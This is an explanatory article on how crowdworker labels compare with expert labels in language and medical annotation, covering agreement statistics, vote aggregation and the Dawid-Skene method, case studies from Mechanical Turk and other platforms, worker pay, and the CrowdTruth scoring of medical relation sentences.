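# Crowdworker and expert labels compared in language and medical annotation

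## How crowd and expert labels are compared

Annotation, or labelling, means attaching a judgment to an item so that the item can train or test a computer model. The judgment may be a category (this post is harmful), a score (these two words are similar, 8 out of 10) or a marked stretch of text (these words name a drug). A model trained on the labels learns to reproduce them. Researchers usually evaluate the model by counting how often its output matches a gold standard, a set of labels they treat as correct. Gold standards also contain errors. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a much-used dataset for finding names in text; 23.9% in TACRED, a dataset of relations between named things; and perhaps 30% in GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled for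 emotion.

For many tasks, the natural choice is an expert, meaning an annotator chosen for subject knowledge or long practice with the task. Experts are few, busy with other work, and expensive. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues said they tried crowdworkers instead because large hand-annotated language collections were expensive. Crowdworkers do small tasks through an online platform, usually anonymously, for a little money or a chance at a prize, and are not chosen for subject knowledge.

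Snow and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where a researcher posts a batch of short forms, sets a price for each, and chooses how many different accounts should fill in each one. Workers take as many forms as they like, so a few people often do much of the work. The researcher can admit only workers who have a good approval record or who pass a qualification test (a short graded task), and can later refuse payment or add a bonus.

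*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) compared two ways of marking which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Trained undergraduates cost about $0.70 per finished label. Crowdworkers cost $0.33, and each of their finished labels drew on 20 to 25 separate judgments, at about a cent and a half per judgment. All of those judgments together cost less than the price of one label from a trained undergraduate. Whether the crowd is better value depends on how its judgments are combined and how the result is checked.

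### Measuring agreement

The simplest check is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. But people who pay no attention will also agree some of the time, and more often when there are few categories or when one category is very common.

Suppose two annotators read the same 200 posts and sort them into harmless and harmful. Each calls 90% of the posts harmless, and they agree on 85%. That sounds respectable. But had they handed out labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "harmless" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the posts and both "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, divides the agreement found beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

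kappa = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low score is fair in this case because each annotator flagged 20 posts as harmful, but they had only 5 of those posts in common.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items, which makes it hard to compare across studies. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items. When half the items are harmful, their kappa is 0.64. When only 5% are harmful, chance agreement rises to about 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, even though both annotators are as accurate as before. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that high chance-corrected agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. For example, two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a kappa of 1.

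Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance if everyone drew labels from a common pool. It allows any number of annotators and works with missing labels, which suits crowd data because hardly any worker labels every item. It can also treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Klaus Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to accept labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. Klie and colleagues list several such sets of cut-offs and call them arbitrary.

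For scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Two raters can correlate perfectly without ever giving the same score, for example if one always scores two points higher than the other. For marked text, the usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the annotator marked). If a text contains 100 drug names and a worker marks 80 phrases, 60 of which are drug names, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67.

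### Combining several votes

Crowd studies commonly collect several labels for each item and merge them into one, a step called aggregation. In majority voting, the most common label is chosen. The Marquis de Condorcet published the central theorem behind this method in 1785, in work about juries. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) sets out the formula and its later extensions.

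If three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, more often than any one of them. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, which add up to 0.784. A majority of five such workers is right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If workers are right less than half the time, each extra pair of votes makes the majority less accurate.

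| How often the majority is right (%) | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker right 70% of the time, errors independent | 70 | 78 | 84 | 90 | over 99.9 |
| Each worker right 45% of the time, errors independent | 45 | 43 | 41 | 38 | 16 |
| Each worker right 70% of the time on average, errors shared | 70 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 80 |

In the shared-error row, workers are right 82.5% of the time on four fifths of the items but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Their average is still 70% (0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.70). Voting corrects the occasional errors on the ordinary items, but most workers are wrong on the misleading ones, so voting makes the wrong answer nearly certain there. Accuracy therefore levels off at about 80%, however many votes the researcher buys. A medical term with a misleading everyday meaning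 could produce this pattern, as could a dangerous skin lesion that looks harmless to an untrained person.

Workers' votes can be correlated even if the workers never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes become correlated whenever they have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of thinking about it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that such common causes are normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Crowdworkers share them too, since they all look at the same picture and read the same short instructions. In the encyclopedia's version of the jury theorem, a very large group is right about as often as the evidence supports the right answer.

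Researchers cannot tell from the votes alone which items are misleading. In the example above, workers split about 82 to 18 for the right answer on ordinary items and 80 to 20 for the wrong answer on misleading ones. A 7 to 2 vote could come from either kind of item. A researcher who assumed that the nine workers were independent and each 70% accurate would calculate an almost 99% chance that the seven are right.

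Counting every vote equally wastes information when some workers are more accurate than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that for independent voters on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If five of the weaker workers disagree with the strong one, their combined weight is 2.03, so the strong worker's answer still wins, with about a 54% chance of being right. If a sixth weaker worker joined the five, their answer would win instead.

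Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, so the group would do better to let one of its strong members decide. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong members decide the answer when they agree, and the three weaker ones break the tie when they do not. For voters whose errors are linked, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping them into a bloc, settling the bloc's answer internally and weighting that answer once, which requires knowing which voters share errors.

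### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Weighted voting requires an estimate of each worker's accuracy. Snow and colleagues estimated it by testing workers on items that experts had already labelled. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without expert labels. They were working on medical records, where several doctors take a history from the same patient, the histories differ, and nobody knows the patient's true answer.

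It may seem odd that anyone can mark an exam without the answers, but patterns of agreement carry a surprising amount of information. Imagine a yes-or-no task in which both answers are equally common, and three workers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researcher does not know these figures but can see how often each pair agrees: Ana and Ben on 66% of items, Ana and Cleo on 58%, Ben and Cleo on 54%. Give each worker a margin over guessing, equal to twice the accuracy minus one. If errors are independent, twice a pair's agreement rate minus one equals the product of the pair's margins. That gives three equations:

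- Ana × Ben = 0.32
- Ana × Cleo = 0.16
- Ben × Cleo = 0.08

Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's margin, 0.64. If Ana does better than guessing, her margin is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The other two accuracies can then be calculated from hers.

The Dawid-Skene method extends this idea to any number of workers and categories. It also replaces the single accuracy figure with a table for each worker, called a confusion matrix, which records how often the worker gives each label to items of each true category. The calculation goes round in a loop:

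1. Make a first guess at the true label of every item, for instance from the share of votes that each label received.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth. Fill in every worker's confusion matrix, and count how common each category is.
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of each possible true label for each item. For a given label, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each worker would have answered as they did if that label were true, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
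4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of loop expectation maximisation (EM). *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the quality of the solution it reaches is hard to guarantee in general, so Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure" slightly overstates its reliability.

Passonneau and Carpenter illustrate step 3 with a case in which the method overturns the majority. Category A makes up 20% of items and category B 80%. Two annotators say A, but they also give that label to 40% and 30% of true B items, respectively. The third, who is more accurate, says B. The product for A is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives B a probability of 89%. A worker who clicks "harmless" nine times in ten whatever the post contains has no effect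 on the result, because the click is equally likely whether or not the post is harmless. If only a few workers reliably give the wrong answer, their labels are as useful as those of workers who reliably give the right one.

This method assumes that workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose that Ben and Cleo are misled by some of the same items, so that they agree on 62% of items instead of 54%, while everyone's accuracy stays the same. The same equations now estimate Ana's accuracy at 73%, Ben's at 85% and Cleo's at 67%, which puts Ana well behind Ben even though she is still the most accurate of the three. In the same way, the method will give too little weight to the votes of a lone specialist in a crowd of lay people who share a misconception.

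Passonneau and Carpenter saw linked errors of this kind in an earlier project on names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. In their study of 45 words, the trained students had an alpha below 0.5 on 20, yet for 42 of the words the model assigned at least 80% of the crowd-based labels a probability above 0.99. Those probabilities assume that as many as 25 workers err independently, an assumption that linked errors would violate. Passonneau and Carpenter left item difficulty out of the model to keep it simple, and say that including it would have been more realistic and would have widened the uncertainty about each worker's accuracy. Some other models, such as GLAD (2009), include a difficulty term for each item.

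Among the dataset papers in Klie and colleagues' survey for which merging labels was relevant, 34% reported majority voting and only about 1% reported a probabilistic method. Researchers have recently also used the method to combine labels from several language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when the models have different error patterns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to only two models. Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to solve for their two unknown accuracies with equations like Ana's, and the study used 400 human gold labels to anchor its estimates.

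### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a set of labels is, and validity is whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Kappa and alpha measure only reliability. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, since annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right. They add that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

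Agreement between workers can be a very misleading guide to the accuracy of their vote, as the two kinds of 70% worker in the voting table show. When both answers are equally common, two workers with independent errors agree on 58% of items, for a kappa of 0.16. Two workers with shared errors agree on about 70%, for a kappa of 0.41. A researcher choosing a crowd by its agreement would pick the workers with shared errors, even though their vote can never get much beyond 80% accuracy and the vote of workers with independent errors has no such limit. In practice, a panel rating machine-written text can be very consistent and still fail to track expert ratings.

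Low agreement can also be interpreted in more than one way. It may come from carelessness or vague instructions, but Klie and colleagues note that on some subjective tasks an item has no single correct label, and disagreement is then part of what the labels should record. To test validity, a researcher needs to compare the crowd's labels with a source outside the crowd, and nearly every study of crowdworkers uses expert labels for this.

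### Three questions for every study

The term "expert" covers a wide range of annotators. In Passonneau and Carpenter's comparison, the trained annotators were students at Vassar, Barnard and Columbia who practised on fifty sentences for each word and discussed them with one of the dictionary's designers. They knew the task far better than a passing crowdworker did, but they were not lexicographers, so matching them does not show that a crowd can match lexicographers.

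The source of the gold labels can favor one group. Experts have an advantage if they helped write the gold labels they are tested against, and crowdworkers have one if the gold labels are their own consensus. Passonneau and Carpenter had no outside standard, and their model estimated the true word senses from the crowdworkers' labels alone. When a student's label differs from the model's, we therefore cannot tell from the difference which is wrong.

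Combining labels from several people raises accuracy, so a panel of non-experts can match a single expert even when each member is less accurate. If nine workers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is about as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts, again with independent errors, would be right 97% of the time. Averaging also makes scores more accurate. If a rater's random error is as large as the real differences between items, that rater's scores correlate at 0.71 with the truth, and the average of four such raters correlates at 0.89. Passonneau and Carpenter preferred a label built from many crowdworkers to a label from one trained student. That may well be the right comparison for a buyer on a fixed budget, since twenty-odd crowdworker judgments cost less than one careful judgment, but it leaves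 open whether any of the workers knew as much as the student.

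## Five language tasks on Mechanical Turk in 2008

Snow and colleagues bought 21,690 labels on Mechanical Turk for $25.82. Their experiment is the standard reference in language research for the claim that a cheap panel can stand in for an expert. They picked five tasks that already had expert labels, wrote short instructions with examples, and collected ten labels for each item, each from a different account. Workers chose an answer from a list or gave a number within a fixed range.

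| Task | Items | Cost | Ten workers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | 100 headlines, 7 scores each | $2.00 | correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Word similarity | 30 word pairs | $0.20 | correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Textual entailment | 800 sentence pairs | $8.00 | 89.7% correct | experts agreed on 91% and 96% |
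| Order of events | 462 verb pairs | $13.86 | 94% correct | none for this version of the task |
| Word sense | 177 uses of "president" | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

### Four workers for one expert

In the emotion task, workers scored a news headline from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and from −100 to 100 for valence, or how negative or positive it was overall. In the sample answer for a headline about the outcry over a North Korean nuclear test, surprise scored 40, anger, disgust and fear 30 each, sadness 20 and joy 0, with a valence of −50. The experts were six annotators who had scored the same headlines for a 2007 research competition. Snow and colleagues do not describe the annotators' training, and it is not obvious what would qualify someone as an expert in judging a headline's emotions.

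A single expert's scores correlated at 0.60 with the average of the other five, and a single worker's scores correlated at 0.43 with an average of five experts. Snow and colleagues then averaged the scores of every possible group of two to ten workers. Groups of four reached a correlation of 0.61, which is the source of the well-known finding that four non-experts equal one expert. Since a dollar bought 3,500 worker labels, they calculated that a dollar bought the equivalent of at least 875 expert labels.

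The number of workers it took to match an expert varied a great deal between emotions:

| Correlation with the experts' average | One expert | One worker | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Valence | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
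| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, partly because the experts agreed so poorly with one another about it. The experts agreed well on fear, and even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert. Someone planning a new project could not have known in advance which case it would resemble, so the figure of four workers is not a reliable guide.

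Snow and colleagues averaged the workers' labels but evaluated the experts individually. If the experts' errors were independent and about equally large, the single-expert figures imply that the average of two experts would have correlated at about 0.70 with the average of five others, as well as ten workers did.

Snow and colleagues also argue that the workers' labels were good enough to improve the gold standard, because an expert agreed more closely with a pool of experts and workers than with experts alone. The averages printed in their table show a gain of 0.027, but two of them appear to be swapped. The seven separate rows give very weak evidence for adding workers' labels to the gold standard, because their recalculated average rises only from 0.602 to 0.606 and agreement falls slightly for fear, joy and surprise.

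### Similarity, entailment, event order and word sense

In the word similarity task, workers rated how similar 30 pairs of words were, from 0 to 10. The pairs ranged from near-synonyms such as "boy" and "lad" to unrelated words such as "noon" and "string". Ten people finished the job less than 11 minutes after it went online, for two cents each. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.952 with ratings published in 1991, about as high as the correlations between earlier studies. But the 1991 ratings were also averages, over 38 people, so this result mostly shows that different groups of English speakers rate the similarity of everyday words in much the same way.

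In the textual entailment task, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a sentence saying that the government plans to raise oil prices. With ten votes per pair, the majority matched the gold label 89.7% of the time. This was close to the rate at which experts had agreed with one another, which was 91% in one part of the collection and 96% in another. Individual workers varied widely in accuracy, and many did only the minimum of 20 pairs.

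For event order, workers saw a passage with two verbs highlighted and said which event happened first. In one passage, a witness to a plane explosion says that something blew up and that people then saw two fireballs, so "blew" comes before "saw". The majority vote of ten workers was right 94% of the time.

In the word-sense task, workers read a paragraph containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company or other organization, the head of a country other than the United States, or the US President. The majority disagreed with the gold standard on just one of the 177 examples, a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, whom the gold standard listed as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers correctly rejected that label. The crowd caught an expert's mistake, but any attentive reader could have done the same, and software already scored 98%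 on the same word.

### Correcting workers with gold labels

To give better workers more weight, Snow and colleagues compared each worker's answers with expert labels on some of the items and used the results to weight the worker's votes on others. The underlying model is Dawid and Skene's, with the error rates taken from an answer key. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

log [P(yes given the votes) / P(no given the votes)] = log [P(yes) / P(no)] + the sum over workers of log [P(worker's vote if the truth is yes) / P(worker's vote if the truth is no)]

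If the total is above zero, the label is yes. The formula can give a worker's "yes" and "no" different weights, which a weight based on accuracy alone cannot do.

Suppose yes and no are equally common, and one worker says yes to 90% of the true yes items but also to 40% of the true no items. A yes from this worker is weak evidence, adding log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 to the log-odds of yes. A no is rarer and stronger evidence, adding log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. Suppose this worker says no to an item, while two others, each right 70% of the time on both kinds of item, say yes. The two yes votes add 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. The total is −0.10, so the label is no, against the majority, with a probability of about 52%.

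This correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 on event order, across panels of two to ten workers. The word-sense labels could not be improved. For the emotion scores, Snow and colleagues used a version that estimates how far each worker tends to score too high or too low and how erratic the worker is, which raised the correlation by an average of only 0.6%.

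They describe the method as needing a small amount of expert-labelled data, but their test does not show how small. They split the items into twenty parts and predicted the labels in each part using the workers' records on the other nineteen. Each prediction therefore drew on gold labels for 95% of the items, and a researcher with that many would have little need for crowd labels. The correction also cannot help with sentences that mislead even the workers with the best records.

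### Training a system on the labels

Most buyers of labels want them for training a model, so Snow and colleagues also tested how useful the emotion scores were for training. They built a deliberately simple system that gives each word the average score of the training headlines containing it, then scores a new headline by averaging the scores of its words. They trained one version on each expert's scores for 100 headlines and others on the workers' scores for the same headlines. They tested every version on 900 other headlines, using the five remaining experts' average score as the gold standard.

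On five of the seven measures, a system trained on a single set of workers' labels, with one label per score, beat the average system trained on one expert's labels. The paper reports that valence needed two sets, but the correlation it prints for two sets (0.146) is lower than the expert-trained system's (0.159). For joy, ten sets were not enough. The oddest result was for fear, where ten workers' combined labels did not match an expert's agreement with the other experts, yet one set of workers' labels trained a better system than an expert's labels did (0.176 against 0.159).

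Snow and colleagues suggest that this happened because every individual, expert or not, has a strong personal bias. A system trained on the labels of an expert who sees menace in every political headline will learn to do the same. In a single set of crowd labels, different workers score different headlines, so their biases partly cancel out when the system averages over headlines. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a system on a set in which different headlines were labeled by different experts. If the explanation is right, such a system should also beat one trained on a single expert's labels.

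All of these systems correlated weakly with the gold standard. The average correlation over the seven measures was 0.122 for systems trained on one expert's labels and 0.191 for those trained on ten workers' labels, and the winning margin on surprise was only 0.061 to 0.060. The two kinds of label might have ranked differently with a better system trained on more headlines.

### How far the result reaches

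Snow and colleagues chose tasks they felt would be "sufficiently natural and learnable for non-experts". All five draw on skills that a fluent reader already has, so the results provide little evidence about work that depends on knowledge the workers lack.

Snow and colleagues also made one of the tasks much easier. The event-order labels came from TimeBank, a collection of texts whose annotators choose among fourteen relations between events, such as one event happening during another. Snow and colleagues kept only two relations, "strictly before" and "strictly after", and used only verbs. Experts had agreed at a rate of 0.77 on the full task, which also covers nouns. The crowd's 0.94 doesn't show that it did better, because a guess on the reduced task is right half the time and the selection left out every pair with a less clear-cut relation. They used the expert labels to pick out the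 pairs with a clear order, but in a new text someone would have to find those pairs first.

"President" was also an easy choice, with three senses that are simple to tell apart. *Anveshan* (Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues, 2010) studied ten common words with an average of 9.5 dictionary senses, and had both trained annotators and Mechanical Turk workers label three of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for "long", 0.54 for "fair" and 0.49 for "quiet" among the five or six trained annotators, and 0.15, 0.25 and 0.08 among the 14 or 15 workers. The number of senses cannot fully explain the low agreement, since "quiet" had the fewest senses (six) and the lowest agreement.

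For "fair", Bhardwaj and colleagues found one group of five workers with an alpha of 0.61, higher than that of the trained annotators. There are 2,002 ways to choose five people from fourteen, so the best group's alpha would be high partly by chance. When the researchers pooled this group with the trained annotators, alpha fell to 0.43. The workers were consistent with one another but distinguished the word's senses differently from the trained annotators.

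Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that a few trained annotators are better than a larger number of untrained ones on this task. However, they measured agreement and did not test whether the workers' combined vote was correct. Passonneau, who worked on this study, later favored crowd labels for word sense in work with Carpenter, but with more votes per item and a statistical model. The contrast with "president" shows that taking a simple majority of ten votes is not reliable in general, even within a single kind of task.

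### Part-of-speech tags on Twitter

Six years after Snow and colleagues' experiment, Hovy, Plank and Søgaard (2014), in *Experiments with crowdsourced re-annotation of a POS tagging data set*, tested crowdworkers on part-of-speech tagging, which means marking every word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. Researchers had largely assumed that crowdworkers couldn't do this task. The study took 14,619 words and symbols from Twitter messages that already had expert tags and collected five new tags for each through CrowdFlower, another crowd platform. Workers saw one word in bold with two words on either side and chose from twelve categories, each with a few examples. They needed a basic trust rating on the platform and had to answer four test items correctly to take part. The study had 177 contributors and paid five cents for ten words, which comes to about $365 for the whole collection.

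The majority vote matched the expert tag 79.5% of the time. Estimating each worker's competence raised this to 79.9%, and discarding tags that an online dictionary ruled out for the word raised it further, to 80.8%. Professional annotators agree with one another only about 90% of the time on this task, so the crowd was roughly ten points behind.

For 1,497 items, about a tenth of the total, none of the five workers gave the expert's answer, so no method of combining their votes could have recovered it. Most of these cases involved a few recurring confusions. The experts had put colons and ellipses in a catch-all category, while most workers called them punctuation. The experts labelled "my" and "your" as determiners, the class that includes "the", while most workers called them pronouns, as many people learned to do at school. The workers lacked the experts' conventions, which slightly longer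 instructions might have supplied.

Hovy and colleagues then trained some taggers on crowd labels and others on expert labels, and tested them on three other Twitter collections. The crowd-trained taggers were 2.6 points less accurate on average. When the tags were fed to a program that finds names, the crowd-trained taggers did as well as the expert-trained ones (75.7% to 76.2%, against 75.8%). They did worse when the tags were fed to a program that groups words into phrases, scoring at most 75.9%, against 80.0%.

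### Classical Arabic grammar

In *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank*, Dukes (2013) asked Mechanical Turk workers to review part-of-speech tags for 500 words of the Quran. Software had produced the tags, and annotators had partly corrected them. Six workers, who had each passed a test of five hard questions on Arabic grammar, reviewed the tags independently. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to an average of 91.2%, a gain of about eight words.

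Dukes compared this with a website where about 100 unpaid volunteers suggested corrections to the grammatical analysis of the whole Quran, and editors checked the suggestions against standard reference works. After three months, accuracy was 92.5%. Dukes then let some volunteers with good records and suitable academic credentials veto other people's suggestions. Accuracy reached 96.9% at six months and 98.7% at twelve.

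These supervisors mainly filtered out bad suggestions. Before they arrived, 74% of the volunteers' suggestions led to a correction. Afterwards, 96% of the suggestions that the supervisors didn't veto led to one, but the rate for everything the volunteers submitted was still 74%. The volunteers' suggestions had not improved, but the editors had fewer bad ones to look up.

Discussion also settled questions that a vote might have decided wrongly. In one case, the software had tagged a word as feminine. Commentators take the word to refer to angels, and one contributor objected to the tag. A second annotator defended it because the word's ending looks feminine. A third counted the pronouns used for angels elsewhere in the text and found both genders. The first contributor then found the word in a classical dictionary, which treats it as grammatically masculine, and the project changed the tag.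 Workers who fill in a multiple-choice form independently cannot share this kind of evidence.

The comparison is uneven, however. The 91.2% appears to be an average over six separate reviews, so the paid workers' answers were not combined by vote, as those of Snow and colleagues' workers were. The volunteers had months and worked on the whole text. The two scores also measure different things, because the workers reviewed only parts of speech, while a word on the website counted as correct only if its gender, case and every other feature were right. Dukes attributes the volunteers' higher accuracy to expert supervision and discussion. The volunteers were already ahead before the supervisors arrived, but by only 1.3 points.

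### Objections to the platform

Researchers took up Mechanical Turk quickly. In *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) reported that by November 2010, a search of the main archive of language-processing papers found 86 that had used it. They thought the enthusiasm was misplaced on grounds of both quality and ethics.

On quality, they contrast "president" with Bhardwaj and colleagues' harder words. They also cite a study in which a simple statistical classifier sorted businesses into categories better than the workers did, and another in which the researchers asked for native English speakers but could not enforce the requirement. They estimate that only 15,059 to 42,912 of the more than 500,000 registered workers were active, and that 3,011 to 8,582 people did 80% of the tasks. If these estimates are right, many supposedly separate datasets from those years contain the judgments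 of the same few thousand people.

They objected mainly to the pay. In surveys, workers earned less than $2 an hour on average. Many researchers assumed that workers were hobbyists, but 20% of those surveyed named the platform as their main source of income and another 50% as a secondary one. The 20% who relied on it most did over a third of the work. Workers had no union and no guarantee of payment for work they had done properly. Snow and colleagues paid two cents for thirty similarity ratings, so a worker would have had to finish all thirty in 36 seconds to earn $2 an hour.

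Fort and colleagues reject the idea that a surplus of workers explained the low pay, since researchers often had trouble finding enough people with the right skills. They compare Mechanical Turk to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer low prices and owners of good cars stop selling. They argue that researchers who could not tell careful workers from cheats paid everyone little, so careful workers left and inexperienced newcomers replaced them. Low pay would therefore eventually harm the quality of the labels as well as the workers. Fort and colleagues also fear that funders will treat crowd prices as normal and refuse to pay for expert annotation. They recommend games, better annotation software and platforms with guaranteed minimum pay.

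Workers' own accounts support much of the criticism. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she began working full-time on the platform in 2015 after an illness meant she had to work from home, and disputes the argument that people like her freely chose low pay. Krista Pawloski, who began in 2008, writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article published by In These Times, that clients could reject finished work without paying for it and face no consequences. She cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

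Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, so nobody can repeat these experiments there. Pawloski writes that competitors such as Prolific, Appen and Mercor had by then taken over a growing share of the work.

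## Fifteen crowdworkers against one medical student on causes and treatments

The five tasks that Snow and colleagues chose require only fluent reading, but annotating medical papers seems to require more. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2016), Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty tested whether using enough crowdworkers can make up for their lack of medical knowledge. Relation extraction means deciding whether a sentence states a particular relation between two terms, for example that a drug treats a disease. They concluded that the crowd did as well as medical experts, but their experts were third-year medical students, and only one student read each sentence.

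### Sentences, students and workers

The sentences come from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A program selected them by distant supervision, which takes pairs of terms that a reference database lists as related, such as antibiotics and typhus, and collects sentences containing both. Many of these sentences don't state the relation, so someone has to check them. Crowdworkers labelled all 3,984 sentences, and medical students labelled a random sample of 975.

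The students attended American universities, had just taken the United States Medical Licensing Examination and were waiting for their results. They answered yes or no to whether each sentence stated the relation that the database lists for the two terms.

Fifteen CrowdFlower workers labeled each sentence, and they had a harder question. They chose among fourteen options: twelve relations (treats, causes, prevents, diagnoses, symptom, side effect and so on), "other" and "none". Each relation came with a definition and an example, and workers could tick more than one. Anyone who ticked "none" had to explain why in a text box, so that "none" would not be the quickest way to finish the form, according to Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, a follow-up that reuses the 975 sentences.

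Two smaller crowd tasks supported the main one. In the first, workers completed terms that the program had cut short. In an example from the notes to CrowdTruth's *Medical Relation Extraction* dataset, the program had only "fever" where the text had "viral hemorrhagic fever". In the second, workers marked the direction of the relation, such as whether A causes B or B causes A.

To remove careless workers, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *CrowdTruth Measures for Language Ambiguity*, first set aside the sentences with the most disagreement, so that workers weren't penalized for being assigned confusing sentences. They then removed workers who disagreed with the others too often on the remaining sentences.

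### The CrowdTruth score

Dumitrache and colleagues did not take a majority vote. They gave every sentence a score for each relation, in four steps:

1. Write each worker's answer as a list of fourteen numbers, with 1 for every option the worker ticked and 0 for the rest.
2. Add up the lists of all the workers who read the sentence.
3. To score a relation, divide its votes by the square root of the sum of the squares of all fourteen totals. The result is the cosine of the angle between the actual votes and an imaginary set of votes that all went to this relation. It runs from 0 to 1.
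4. If the score reaches a chosen cut-off, count the sentence as stating the relation.

One sentence describes renal osteodystrophy, a bone disease, as "a general complication of chronic renal failure". Ten votes went to "cause", two to "symptom", and one each to "diagnose", "location" and "associated with". The score for "cause" is therefore

10 / √(10² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 10 / √107 ≈ 0.97

"Symptom" scores 0.19 and the three options with a single vote score about 0.10 each.

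The score also depends on how the other votes divide. "If TB is a concern, a PPD is performed", a sentence about a skin test for tuberculosis, received seven votes for "diagnose", three for "treat", three for "associated with" and one each for "prevent" and "other". "Diagnose" scores 7 / √69 ≈ 0.84 with fewer than half of the votes. If the other eight votes had all gone to "treat", it would have scored only 0.66 and missed a cut-off of 0.7.

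When the labels are used to train a classifier, each sentence's score also determines its weight. With a cut-off of 0.5, the renal sentence is a positive example of "cause" with a weight of 0.97. The tuberculosis sentence scores 0.36 for "treat", so it is a negative example with a weight of 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. A sentence for which nobody ticked "treat" would be a stronger negative example.

### Disagreement as information

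Aroyo and Welty (2015) explain the reasoning behind the score in *Truth Is a Lie* by comparing two sentences about antibiotics and typhus. The first calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker ticked "treats". The second reports that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. This implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it, and workers split between "treats" and "prevents". A majority vote could give both sentences the same label. Aroyo and Welty would rather record that the second is a poor example for learning how people write about treatment.

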